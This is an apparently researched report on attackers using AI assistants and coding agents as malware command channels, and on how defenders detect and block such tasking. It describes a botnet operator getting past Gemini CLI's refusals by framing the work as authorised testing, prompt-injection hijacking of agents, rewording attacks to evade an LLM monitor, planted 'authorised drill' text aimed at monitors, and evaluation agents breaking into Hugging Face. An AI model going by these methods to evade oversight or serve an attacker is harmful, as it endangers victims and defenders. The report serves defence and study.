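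Unlike SesameOp, this method uses a model, but only to read the page and repeat what is there. The person who runs the website chooses the command. Some safeguards were meant to block data that looked obviously malicious or sensitive, but the researchers found a way past them.

The method works only on a machine the attacker has already infected, because an implant on the machine must open the assistant and act on its answers. In a companion article, Check Point said it had not seen attackers use the method in active campaigns.

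Even when no account is involved, the AI provider can cut the channel. The attacker still needs a website, and the provider's servers visit it, so the provider can refuse to fetch it. The exchange is harder for the victim's employer to stop. Blocking known malicious sites on the company network would not work, because the infected computer never contacts the site directly.

Check Point reported the findings to both vendors. Microsoft confirmed them and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. According to Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), Microsoft did not say what it had changed, and it advised organisations to use several layers of defence. As of 20 February, xAI had not commented publicly on any changes to Grok. Check Point Research wants providers to require users to sign in, which would give providers an account to suspend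 but would also end anonymous use of these assistants.

Darktrace's *Living off the AI*, from November 2026, shows that attackers could also use Claude Code agents' shared memory as a covert channel.

### Letting models choose the next action

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows implant designed to work without a person writing its orders. Instead, commercial language models choose its next action. Fetterman works at Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, which calls the implant CLOSEDQUORUM and believes it is the first publicly documented Windows implant to work this way. CLOSEDQUORUM is meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

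CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to query up to four models in turn, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google. Each votes for an action, and the malware carries out the one with the most votes, using DeepSeek's vote to break a tie. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists the options, which include stealing data, running malicious code inside another program and establishing persistence. The models can also vote to "move", but the sample contained no code to do so.

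An implant that uses several providers is more likely to get an answer when one model refuses or fails to respond. If every model fails, the implant waits and tries again.

Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. Fetterman examined the program's code to determine how the voting works. The publicly distributed version contained placeholder keys, so it could not have obtained votes, and Talos did not see the whole system run. Development versions show that the developer could insert working keys when building the program. Other traces connect the developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud, dating back to 2025. The intent was probably criminal, but it is unknown whether the design works in practice.

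Fetterman calls this autonomous command and control, with the AI providers as the C2 infrastructure. That stretches the usual meaning of the term, because no remote person sends the implant orders. The developer set the task and the possible actions in advance, and the models choose among those actions. This resembles the ordinary agent loop, and CLOSEDQUORUM could be described as a small agent that belongs to the attacker, with far fewer possible actions than a coding agent.

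The implant can keep working unattended, but the attacker depends on companies that can refuse requests, limit their number or cut off access. Fetterman lists these among the design's weaknesses, along with badly formed answers and the predictable tie-break. A provider that identifies one of the keys can also revoke it, a problem that Check Point's method avoided.

A model may not improve such a simple implant. A programmer could write a fixed rule to establish persistence and then steal data, without querying AI services from four companies. In February, Check Point Research described the practical effect of AI-driven malware in general as limited and often easy to reproduce with conventional decision rules. It expected AI to be more useful for deciding which victims and files were worth an attacker's time.

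*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, an infostealer that existed by October. It steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, then uses language models to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. This role is narrower than choosing commands to run on the machine, and it suits a language model better because fixed rules cannot easily judge the value of a stranger's accounts.

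Check Point forecasts that ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them, might use a model to make similar judgements about which files matter most. Many security products raise an alarm only after a program has encrypted a large number of files. By encrypting only the most important files, an attacker could do serious damage before reaching that threshold. Check Point does not report an attack that worked this way.

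Malware can also use a model to write code while the malware is running. Google Cloud reported in February 2026 that a malware family called HONESTCUE made experimental use of the API for Google's Gemini models, requesting code that would download and run the next stage of the malware. The attacker has already chosen this step, and the model writes the code to carry it out.

An attacker could avoid AI services by packing a model inside the malware, so that no provider could see or block the requests. But the malware would be much larger and need more computing power, and the model would be harder to update. Check Point Research therefore expects most attackers to prefer a remote model.

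### Running a botnet by talking to an agent

The most detailed account of AI in a working command channel involves an agent on the attacker's side. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, which the security company Trend Micro published in July 2026, draws on more than 200 session logs from Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The logs cover 19 March to 21 April 2026 and record the work of a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro.

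The operator controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and had access to its OpenDental database. The operator asked Gemini CLI in Russian which machines were online or what files a particular computer held, instead of typing commands into the botnet's control system. The agent turned each request into commands for the attacker's server, and the infected computers collected them there. The agent also wrote the server's software, installed it and repaired faults.

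The agent was carrying out its owner's instructions, so it had not been hijacked. The clinic's computers were running a conventional implant without the clinic's consent. They checked the attacker's server for tasks every five seconds and never needed to contact Google's AI service. Someone examining the clinic's network traffic could have found the botnet without learning that an AI was helping to run it.

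The title refers to a server move on 23 March. Security products had begun to block the botnet's old connections, so the operator told the agent to study a migration guide. Six minutes later the new server was running. But when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, the agent reported that no infected machines had connected. It eventually found that the old server was still receiving part of the traffic. The operator shut that server down, and by 15:22 all the machines had reconnected. Restoring control took two hours and 40 minutes, including the break.

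TrendAI also says that the operator did 11% of the work. That figure is the operator's share of the text in the logs, which is a poor measure of work because a one-line instruction may matter more than a page of code. TrendAI reports that the AI wrote twelve times as many words as the operator, but a split of 89% to 11% is a ratio of about eight to one.

Google's safeguards stopped some requests. The operator's standing instructions misrepresented the work as authorised security testing, and the agent often complied as a result, but it refused to write a program that would spread by itself across a network. After some other refusals, it suggested ways for the operator to do the work by hand.

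The written guides may matter more than the speed of a single server move. Three plain-text files, about five kilobytes in total, held the agent's standing instructions, a manual for the botnet and the steps for rebuilding it on a new server. TrendAI argues that shutting down a server still works but achieves less when an attacker can replace it within minutes. Anyone who obtained the files could in principle use them with another capable agent if they got past its safeguards.

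In a study of attackers' prompt logs that Cisco Talos published in August 2026, less capable attackers ended up with limited tools that they could barely update or improve, while sophisticated ones built highly effective systems. This is evidence against TrendAI's conclusion that successful cybercrime no longer depends on skill and experience. Some of TrendAI's own evidence also supports the Talos finding. The botnet's code was simple enough for an experienced developer to write in a day, and in another attempted break-in, the operator failed when the session grew so long that the model lost track of the task.

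Other attackers use AI in this supporting role. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes intrusions into Linux servers that AI assistance sped up.

### An assistant reached through the victim's machine

An infected machine may contact an AI service without receiving orders through it. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a Windows implant that receives its orders from the attacker's own servers over a conventional encrypted connection. The operator can use it to record keystrokes, steal passwords or lock the victim's screen for ransom. The operator can also send a question for an OpenAI model, which the infected machine submits to OpenAI's API before returning the answer. This lets the operator have a model analyse stolen data during the intrusion.

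In NIK C2, the model assists a human operator, but the requests to it come from the victim's computer. On the network this could resemble SesameOp, since an unfamiliar program on the machine is contacting OpenAI. Blocking that connection would have cut off SesameOp's orders, whereas NIK C2's operator would lose the model's help but still have an open command channel.

Talos found at least three versions of the implant and an active server, and concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 was a fully functional system, more than a proof of concept. Raghuprasad argues that analysing data within the session removes a delay that used to give defenders time to respond.

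### A program apparently built for an AI driver

An attacker might also let a model operate the victim's desktop, much as Codex can operate a Mac for its owner. Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (25 November 2026) examines a small Windows program, named Remote AI Agent, that may be designed for this. It polls a relay for jobs, carries them out one at a time and sends back the results. Its 11 tools include ones for taking screenshots, clicking, typing and running scripts. Another checks the computer for security weaknesses, including some that could give an ordinary user administrator rights.

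The program's name is one reason to suspect that an AI model operates it, but anyone can choose a name, so its controls are better evidence. Whoever sends the jobs must request a screenshot, choose an action, wait for the result and request another screenshot. Models normally operate a computer this way, but a person would find it very slow. The program also lacks a live view of the screen and a file browser, which are both common in remote-access malware.

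These are still inferences from the program's design. When the analyst ran it in an isolated test environment, the relay rejected the computer's registration, so no jobs arrived. The program does not name any model or AI service, and an ordinary script could send the same sequence of jobs. The case for an AI driver so far rests on a single analysis of one sample, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 carried out and wrote up.

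The evidence of criminal use is also indirect. The relay's domain hosts a Russian-language control panel for a group of machines that guess Windows remote desktop passwords, which suggests the program is connected to an operation that breaks into computers. But the program runs in a visible window, with a notice that remote control is active and instructions for stopping it.

If a model does sit behind the relay, the infected computer would contact only the relay and might never connect to a known AI company. Check Point Research had anticipated a similar setup, in which attackers use a model on their own server to direct infected machines. CLOSEDQUORUM's design would be easier to notice on a network, because the implant itself has to contact several AI providers.

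### What is new about these channels?

Attackers hid commands in trusted web services long before they used AI. Check Point Research mentions Gmail, Dropbox and Notion as earlier examples. SesameOp used OpenAI in the same way, and its attackers could have stored the same encrypted messages with any of these services. The choice of OpenAI was unusual mainly because companies were used to seeing traffic to AI providers. According to Check Point, many companies allow this traffic by default and few treat it as a way for data to leave. That advantage could shrink as companies begin to monitor AI traffic more closely.

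The Grok and Copilot method departs further from the older practice because it required no account, whereas an attacker who used Dropbox generally needed one that Dropbox could close. The method depended on providers' decisions to let people use the assistants anonymously and to let the assistants fetch almost any page. Providers can reverse either decision without changing the underlying model.

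Delegating decisions to a model is a larger change. Investigators often trace an attack through the server that issues its orders, but an implant like CLOSEDQUORUM has no such server. It sends its requests to companies that also serve thousands of legitimate programs. Those companies can keep records and cut off access, which the owner of a criminal server would have no reason to do. For now, the evidence for this kind of implant comes from code that nobody has reported seeing in an attack.

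The dental clinic case involved real victims, but its command channel was conventional. The AI reduced the work needed to run the channel and rebuild it after a disruption, so defenders can rely less than before on a server takedown to delay an attacker. TrendAI therefore advises them to combine takedowns with blocking on the victim's network and to keep watching for infected machines trying to reconnect.

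## What can defenders detect, and how reliably?

Defenders can look for unauthorised control in network traffic, the processes (running programs) on the endpoint, the agent's logs and stored instructions, and the AI provider's records. What they can find depends on which of the three arrangements is in use.

| Place to look | Authorised remote tasking | Hijacked agent | Malware with an AI service as relay |
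|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Encrypted connections to a known provider | The same, and sometimes a connection to an unfamiliar address | Encrypted connections to a known AI service |
| Processes on the endpoint | The approved agent and the commands it starts | The same agent, perhaps starting unusual commands | An unfamiliar program contacting an AI service |
| Agent's logs and stored instructions | The order and the tool calls that followed | The planted text and the tool calls that followed | Usually nothing |
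| Provider's records | The account, and often the device | The owner's account, with the planted text in its model requests | A key or account, if the service requires one |

### Network traffic

A company firewall can usually record which address a laptop contacted, when, and how much data passed, but not which program on the laptop opened the connection. All three arrangements can therefore look alike in its records.

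Some employers decrypt web traffic on their own networks to inspect it. That could reveal an order sent to an agent in plain language, but it would have revealed little about SesameOp, the backdoor that exchanged messages through OpenAI's service, because the attackers had separately encrypted those messages.

Timing does not help much either, because an agent with scheduled jobs connects at all hours, much as an implant would.

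Network records are most useful where AI traffic is unexpected. If a payroll server that has never contacted an AI provider starts doing so every night, that deserves attention, but the same traffic from a developer's laptop would be routine.

### Matching connections to programs

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the laptop, so it can record which program opened each connection. After investigating SesameOp, Microsoft published a hunt, meaning a search through these stored records for activity that may not have triggered an alert.

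The hunt collects every recorded connection to OpenAI's API and groups them by program. For each program, it counts the connections, the days on which they occurred and the devices involved. Suppose an approved coding agent appears on 400 laptops every working day, and a program nobody recognises appears on one laptop on 60 different days. The second program stands out even if it made very few connections, as an implant might if it waits a long time between them.

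An analyst still has to identify the unfamiliar program, since an employee's home-made tool could produce the same row. The hunt also covers only one provider's API, so defenders would have to adapt it to find malware that uses another company's service or an assistant's public web page.

Program names can also mislead defenders. Sysdig, a security company, found that Claude Code and Codex each run as a distinct program, while Google's Gemini CLI runs through Node, an interpreter that many other programs share. Counting by program name could therefore group Gemini CLI with unrelated software. Malware can also run inside a legitimate program, as SesameOp did. Microsoft lists a separate endpoint alert for the loading technique SesameOp used, but warns that unrelated activity can trigger it.

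The hunt cannot identify a hijacked agent, because the approved agent is still connecting to its usual provider. A hijacking might increase the number of connections, but so would a large ordinary task.

The security company Elastic publishes automatic rules based on similar comparisons. Its *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* describes a rule that raises an alert when a common scripting tool, or a program without a digital signature identifying its publisher, looks up the address of an AI service. The rule is broader than Microsoft's hunt because it covers many providers and some public chat pages. It exempts programs with trusted signatures from certain companies, including Anthropic and Google, but a developer's own Python script could still trigger it.

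Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* rule flags known AI tools on Macs when they connect to destinations they do not normally contact. This could expose a hijacked agent that fetches commands from an attacker's server. Elastic rates the rule's noise as medium and lists several harmless causes of alerts, such as a new add-on connecting to its own service.

To limit false alarms, the rule exempts many familiar destinations, including the AI providers and the code-hosting site GitHub, so commands sent through those services would not trigger it. Some of the agent's connections may also come from programs it started, so analysts need to trace each program back to the one that launched it.

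### What endpoint rules make of ordinary agents

EDR products also look for behaviour typical of intruders, such as reading saved passwords or setting a program to start automatically. Ordinary coding agents now do some of the same things.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines one week of data from the security company's Windows customers in June 2026, measuring hits on detection rules by the number of machines affected. Among the rules that block an action, those for credential access accounted for 56.2% of the hits linked to AI agents, and those for running suspicious code accounted for 28.8%. Among the silent rules, which record activity without blocking it, 38.5% of hits concerned evasion of defences and 34.0% concerned command and control.

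These percentages are each category's share of the hits. They are not false-alarm rates, because Sophos does not report how many agents ran without triggering a rule and does not establish the cause of every hit. They also show that an alert labelled "command and control" can come from an agent doing routine work.

In one case, Codex tried to download an installer from Python's official website with a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads. Sophos' software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations and, about ten minutes after the first attempt, switched to another tool that attackers also favour. Sophos points out that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

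In another case, an add-on for Claude Code decrypted saved browser credentials to automate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the rule correctly blocked it, because the action is risky no matter who starts it. Sophos has adjusted a different rule, more than five years old, that agents were triggering by the way they formatted commands. Such adjustments are risky because any exemption that defenders give a genuine agent also benefits a hijacked one.

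In February, Elastic (2026) introduced a rule that assigns critical severity, its highest level, to endpoint alerts in which the suspicious program or its direct parent is an AI assistant. Elastic reasons that such an alert may reflect prompt injection or a malicious skill. Sophos' data suggest that many of these alerts could be harmless, although the two companies' products use different rules and may not respond to the same events.

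Other Elastic rules detect conditions that are risky but common. *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* detects agents started with their approval prompts turned off. Many developers run agents this way, so the alert will often flag someone who is only trying to save time. *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* detects command shells and scripting tools started by OpenClaw. Elastic's rule follows reports of malicious skills that stole credentials and cryptocurrency, but OpenClaw also starts these programs when its owner gives it legitimate work.

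### A case that stayed ambiguous

Analysts can collect a lot of evidence and still not reach a conclusion, as an investigation by Elastic shows. On 23 July 2026, two separate searches led Elastic's analysts to the same Mac, where Claude Code was running with options that reduced its approval prompts.

A command shell started by Claude Code repeatedly checked a web address until a login page responded. It then sent a username and password and collected spending figures. The session opened a tunnel, a service that gives a program on the laptop a public web address without opening an inbound port. It also installed startup items to keep the tunnel running after a restart.

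The repeated checking resembled an implant contacting its server, and a status message in Russian added to the suspicion. But a developer might do the same things to reach a private dashboard remotely. Elastic traced activity on the machine back to 20 July and still considered both explanations possible.

Several rules each detected only part of the sequence, so analysts had to put the parts together. They also had to recognise that a command reading Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store was harmless, though it looked like theft. Elastic notes that this is documented behaviour for Claude Code.

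Elastic advises defenders to keep such alerts at high severity, reconstruct the session, and record both explanations if the evidence supports them. Process records show which programs ran, but not the conversation in which somebody asked for the work.

### The agent's logs and stored instructions

An agent's transcript can contain the request it was given, the material it read and the tool calls it made. If the developer asked for an architecture diagram and the agent opened a web page and then searched for saved passwords, an investigator can see that the search had nothing to do with the task. The investigator would first check the web page for planted instructions.

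The transcript is less useful when an attacker has taken over the owner's account, because the attacker's messages may look like any other request. An investigator would also need to know which device sent them.

Security companies now sell products that monitor this layer. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) claims that traditional endpoint, network and data-protection controls cannot capture the prompt or the tool call in most workplace AI use. Elastic's investigation illustrates the problem, but neither source shows how often CrowdStrike's product would detect a hijacked agent.

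Transcripts can also be incomplete. Sysdig reports that monitoring system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, reveals activity missing from an agent's interface or logs. For example, a transcript might record that the agent ran a script without listing everything the script did. Defenders therefore need endpoint records to establish what an action did, as well as the transcript to understand its purpose.

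An attacker who can use the owner's account on the laptop may be able to alter logs stored there, so a copy sent promptly to another system is better evidence.

Stored instructions need separate checks, because an attacker may have planted them long before the suspicious session. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* describes a rule that looks for unexpected programs changing an agent's settings. The rule could catch a malicious software package that edits those files, but it could miss a hijacked agent that edits its own, because the agent is expected to make such changes.

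The rule's premise can also fail because a write by an unexpected program may be harmless. On the Mac that Elastic investigated, a general-purpose utility had written to Claude Code's project memory two days before the main activity. This looked unusual, but Elastic's simplest explanation was that the agent had used the utility to update its own notes. In cases like this, the saved text may be more informative than the identity of the program that wrote it. For example, an instruction to keep fetching new orders from a web address would need explaining regardless of which program saved it.

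Long logs take time to read, so investigators have begun using AI to analyse them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews the July 2026 incident in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct more than 17,000 events and said the work took hours instead of days. Commercial models blocked some of the analysis because the logs contained real attack material, so the company ran a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

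### The provider's records

An AI provider can see things that its customers cannot. It may know which account and device sent a command, and it receives the model requests, which contain whatever the agent has read. If planted text hijacks an agent, the text and the tool calls that follow may pass through the provider's systems.

The account still belongs to the owner, so sign-in records alone would look normal. The provider may not know whether an unusual tool call was part of a task the owner wanted. An employer might know that, but might see only some of the provider's records.

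When malware uses an AI service as a relay, the provider may hold the best evidence of who was behind it. The account SesameOp used never ran a model, which is unusual on a service built for running models, but OpenAI identified the account only after Microsoft had found the malware on the victim's network.

Darktrace showed that Claude Code's shared memory could carry hidden commands, so providers may need to check stored data as well as conversations.

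Defenders can have complete records of an attack and still not recognise it. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign, known as GTG-1002, in which attackers used Claude Code to do most of the work in a series of intrusions. They divided the work into small requests that looked harmless. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that the requests were visible but that nobody could recognise the campaign by looking at them one at a time. The company, which sells security products, presents this as a reason to use AI agents for defence.

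Unit 42, the company's threat-research group, describes how attackers who break into an organisation can use its own AI services to run the rest of the attack. This makes them harder to detect because their traffic mixes with the organisation's expected traffic. The victim also pays for the AI use.

### Why most alerts could be false

A detector that is accurate in a laboratory can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because hijacked agents are probably rare. For illustration, suppose a company has 2,000 agents, two of them hijacked, and a detector that catches 95% of hijacked agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it would flag about two hijacked agents and 20 that were not hijacked.

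On average, the detector will produce:

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alerts
- 1,998 × 0.01 = about 20 false alerts

Only 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 20), or roughly 9%, of alerts are real, even though the detector has a 95% detection rate. The rest concern agents that nobody had hijacked.

Improving the detection rate would barely help. Even if the detector caught both hijacked agents every time, only about 9% of alerts would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half, because the company would then get about two false alerts for its two real ones.

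The number of false alerts also depends on the period the false-alarm rate covers. If the 1% rate applied to each day's activity, the company would get about 20 false alerts every day, while the same two agents remained hijacked.

Defenders can reduce false alarms by requiring two kinds of evidence, such as an unfamiliar destination and a tool call that does not fit the task. If each test had the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors were independent, the pair would produce about 1.8 true alerts and 0.2 false ones. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a single harmless task, such as a developer publishing a private dashboard, may trigger network, process and startup rules.

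### Attacks spread over many sessions

Many monitoring systems judge each session separately, so an attacker has a reason to split the work across several. One session might list files, another read a configuration file, a third summarise the credentials in it and a fourth send the summary out as a report. Each request could look like ordinary office work.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing detection of cross-session attacks. Its 54 artificial scenarios include 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary work, and 14 cases of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request.

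Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the detector. It read either each session alone, the complete log of all sessions, or up to 50 messages that a separate program had ranked as most significant.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to recognise by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword the attack sessions that the detector had flagged when reading each one on its own. The model had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses, and had up to six attempts at each session. It succeeded with 90 of the 113 flagged sessions.

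| What the detector read | Attacks caught, original wording (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewording (of 26) | False alarms on ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms on attack-like work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Complete log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The detector in the first row has a perfect score, but it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. After the rewording, it missed nearly half the attacks. The paper states at one point that the rewording completely hid 14 attacks from this detector, but its results support 12.

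Giving the detector the complete log did not solve the problem. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so nothing was cut off. Azarafrooz attributes the missed attacks to dilution, meaning that harmless messages made the suspicious ones harder to notice. After the rewording, the detector missed six attacks in the complete log that it had caught when reading the sessions separately, and caught five that it had missed when reading them separately.

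The selected messages gave the best results after rewording, with 19 attacks caught and fewer false alarms than either alternative. Five attacks escaped all three methods, including one in which several agents coordinated without an explicit plan.

One of the 26 attacks used an agent's persistent memory for command and control. After the rewording, the detector missed it when reading sessions separately but caught it in both the complete log and the selected messages. This is only one scenario, but it most closely resembles the stored instructions that can turn a prompt injection into a lasting channel.

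Using a model to read the logs adds another risk, because the logs may contain text written to influence the model. Some of the benchmark's scenarios end with a message claiming that the earlier activity was an authorised drill and asking the model to withdraw the alert. If the model does so, the benchmark counts the attack as missed.

Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, describes the numbers as directional. The data are synthetic, the detector and the rewording model both come from Anthropic, and the three methods' margins of error overlap. Nearly half the scenarios are attacks, a far higher share than in a company where two agents in 2,000 are compromised.

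The selected-message method, which had the best result, raised no false alarms on ordinary work, but the test had only 14 scenarios. With so few, a method with a true false-alarm rate of almost one in five would still raise none about 5% of the time. A company would need to test far more ordinary activity to find out whether the rate was low enough.

### Traces of agents in real intrusions

Agents that attackers run themselves may leave different traces. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes Unit 42's investigation of intrusions in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard hacking tools. Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the findings.

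In each campaign, the attackers first placed a web shell on a vulnerable web application. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, while agents explored the network, collected credentials and moved to other machines. One agent issued about 800 different commands during 140 minutes of activity over two days. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. The agents organised their commands under section headings in every campaign and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half the campaigns, they left notes in their scripts explaining their reasoning.

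These traces can suggest that an agent did the work, but not whether anyone authorised it. On a web server where nobody uses AI agents, rapid commands with explanatory notes would be a strong reason to investigate. They are weaker evidence on a developer's laptop, because the owner's coding agent may work just as quickly and annotate its scripts the same way, whether or not someone has hijacked it.

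Speed is also weak evidence by itself, since conventional scripts can run commands even faster. Headings and comments are easier to recognise, but an attacker could change them, and a newer model might write differently. Faisal reports that the agents generated new code for each attack, leaving no stable signature to link the campaigns to particular groups. Unit 42's report describes intrusions that investigators found, so it doesn't show how many similar ones they missed.

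### How well can defenders detect autonomous command and control?

In a review published in July 2026, Siddik looks for evidence on an even harder problem, autonomous command and control. Siddik defines this as an agent's ability to keep an operation running, move its foothold and coordinate work across many short-lived computing environments without continuous human direction. Any one machine may hold only a small part of the evidence of such an operation.

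The Hugging Face intrusion is the review's main example. The company reported that the agents moved their command channel between public services and worked through many temporary sandboxes. The incident involved cloud systems, so it provides limited evidence about agents on people's laptops.

Autonomous command and control is the least researched of the five types of risk that Siddik examines. Most of the evidence consists of the preliminary account of the Hugging Face incident and proposed designs for long-running agents. Siddik concludes that researchers have not established which kind of detection system would catch a useful share of such activity, or how many false alarms it would produce. The thousands of actions recorded at Hugging Face show how active the agents were, but not how likely a defender would be to detect them.

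The review covers 99 sources, only 12 of them peer-reviewed, and does not claim to be exhaustive. It does not settle when activity records are enough to tell an agent from a skilled human operator. Unit 42's timings, published four months later, offer some evidence, but they come from known attacks and include no comparison with legitimate agents.

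## What prevents unauthorised tasking?

Detection misses some attacks and flags a lot of ordinary work, so defenders also try to stop unauthorised orders from taking effect. They can act at the source of the orders, at the relay, at the executor, or on the stored instructions that let an attacker keep control. Every defence reduces convenience, and no single one works against stolen accounts, prompt injection and implants alike.

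Several governments published advice on securing agents in 2026. The fullest is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would keep coding agents off any laptop that holds credentials for a company's live systems.

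Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed in August with interim advice, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. The NCSC warns organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent program (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

### Sign-in, pairing and off switches

Where nobody needs remote tasking, the simplest defence is to turn it off. Anthropic and OpenAI each provide switches at two levels.

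| Switch | Who controls it | What it turns off | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude organisation setting | The organisation's administrator | Remote Control for the organisation's accounts | Personal accounts on work laptops |
| Claude device setting | Whoever manages the laptop | Remote Control on that laptop, for every account | Computers the organisation does not manage |
| Codex workspace setting | The ChatGPT workspace's administrator | Remote access through that workspace | Accounts outside the workspace |
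| Codex host setting | The person using the computer | Connections from other devices to that computer | The same person can turn it back on |

Turning off Remote Control leaves no session for a thief with the owner's copied login to join. It also stops the owner from answering the agent from elsewhere, so a task that needs approval may have to wait until the owner is back at the machine. Owners exposed their OpenClaw gateways to the internet partly because setting up a VPN was too much trouble. Some people will likewise look for a way around the loss of Remote Control, so an employer that turns it off may also need to watch for unofficial alternatives.

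If remote tasking stays on, the next defence is a stronger check on who is sending commands. Device checks such as Codex's pairing and Anthropic's optional Trusted Devices can help against a thief with a copied session cookie, whom multi-factor sign-in does not stop. With these checks, the owner has to sign in again or scan another QR code whenever they change phones.

A device check depends on the accuracy of the list of approved devices. Codex shows this list in the host's connection settings. Owners should look for computers on it as well as phones, because one computer running the Codex app can control another. A computer can accept remote work while directing a second machine, so someone who takes over the first may gain a way to reach the second.

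### Limiting network access

An employer could block an AI provider's addresses across the company network. For Claude Code, this would stop remote orders but also the agent's ordinary work, and other staff may lose tools that depend on the same provider. An attacker whose malware uses that provider as a relay could switch to another provider that the company still allows.

Some network arrangements, such as sending model requests through the company's own proxy, disable Remote Control but leave the agent working. In May 2026 Anthropic also listed turning off telemetry (usage reporting) as a possible reason that Remote Control fails to start. These are side effects of how Anthropic built Remote Control, and a later version could remove them, so the device setting is a more dependable way to get the same result.

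A narrower network rule specifies which programs may contact an AI service. Security software on the laptop can let the approved agent connect and block programs it does not recognise. This would stop a simple implant that uses an AI service to pass messages. It might not have stopped SesameOp, which ran inside a legitimate program that could have been on the approved list. The rule also blocks developers' own scripts until somebody approves them.

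A hijacked agent passes this test because it is an approved program, so the useful limit is on the addresses its tools can reach. Mascellino reports that the NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible, then permitting the necessary ones through an allowlist or a "service-aware" proxy, which can distinguish between different uses of the same service.

Suppose the developer's agent reads a planted instruction during the README task and tries to fetch more instructions from an attacker's server. If that server is not on the allowlist, the request fails, and the agent cannot send results there either. But developers consult many sites and download packages from others, so a strict list will often interrupt them.

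Attackers can also use the permitted sites. Brodt and colleagues note that the commands in the 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT's memory were posted on GitHub. Few software companies could block GitHub. A proxy that allows only the company's own projects there would be safer, but it would cut developers off from the public code they use every day.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A sandbox restricts an agent no matter who gave the order, so it is one of the few defences that work against both a stolen account and a prompt injection. It is also the defence that interferes most with everyday work. Software may fail to build because a file is out of reach, and the quickest fix is to loosen the sandbox. The NCSC says agents can also find configuration mistakes or vulnerabilities in their technical controls and use them to escape.

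Reducing the agent's permissions limits the damage if the sandbox fails. ASD's ACSC describes a fictional company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

In another of the agencies' examples, a customer-support system checks a component's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component later, and the agent still relies on the old decision. The remedy is to check authority each time the agent does something sensitive, and to issue credentials that expire when the job ends. On a laptop, an owner can come close to this by running the agent under a separate user account that has no access to personal files or saved logins, but the agent then can't use the browser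 sessions and keys that made it convenient.

The agencies also recommend dividing the work between agents with different roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". For the README task, the Reader would open web pages but could not run commands or use credentials. It would pass its findings to the Actuator, which could edit files but would not see the pages. An instruction planted on a page would reach only the Reader, which could not carry it out.

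This works only if what the Reader can pass on is strictly limited. A free-form summary can include the planted instruction. A form with fixed fields, such as the name and purpose of each software component, leaves less room for an instruction, but it also omits any useful information that the form's designer did not expect.

Approval prompts can help catch an agent's mistakes, although people approve nearly all of them. The agencies recommend that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. They would make approval mandatory only for actions where an error would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. People might pay more attention if there were fewer prompts. To protect against someone using a stolen account, approval would also have to come from somewhere the thief does not control,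 such as the laptop's own keyboard or a second person, which removes much of the benefit of working remotely.

Brodt and colleagues rate defences against promptware by how much they disrupt normal use, how hard they are to install and how much upkeep they need. The ratings are judgements based on stated criteria and do not measure how many attacks each defence stops.

| Defence | How it works | Disruption | Installation effort | Upkeep |
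|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Labels outside text and reminds the model of its task | Low | Low | Low |
| Injection filters | Inspect incoming text for planted instructions | Low | Low | High |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes the steps before the agent reads outside text | Medium | Medium | Low |
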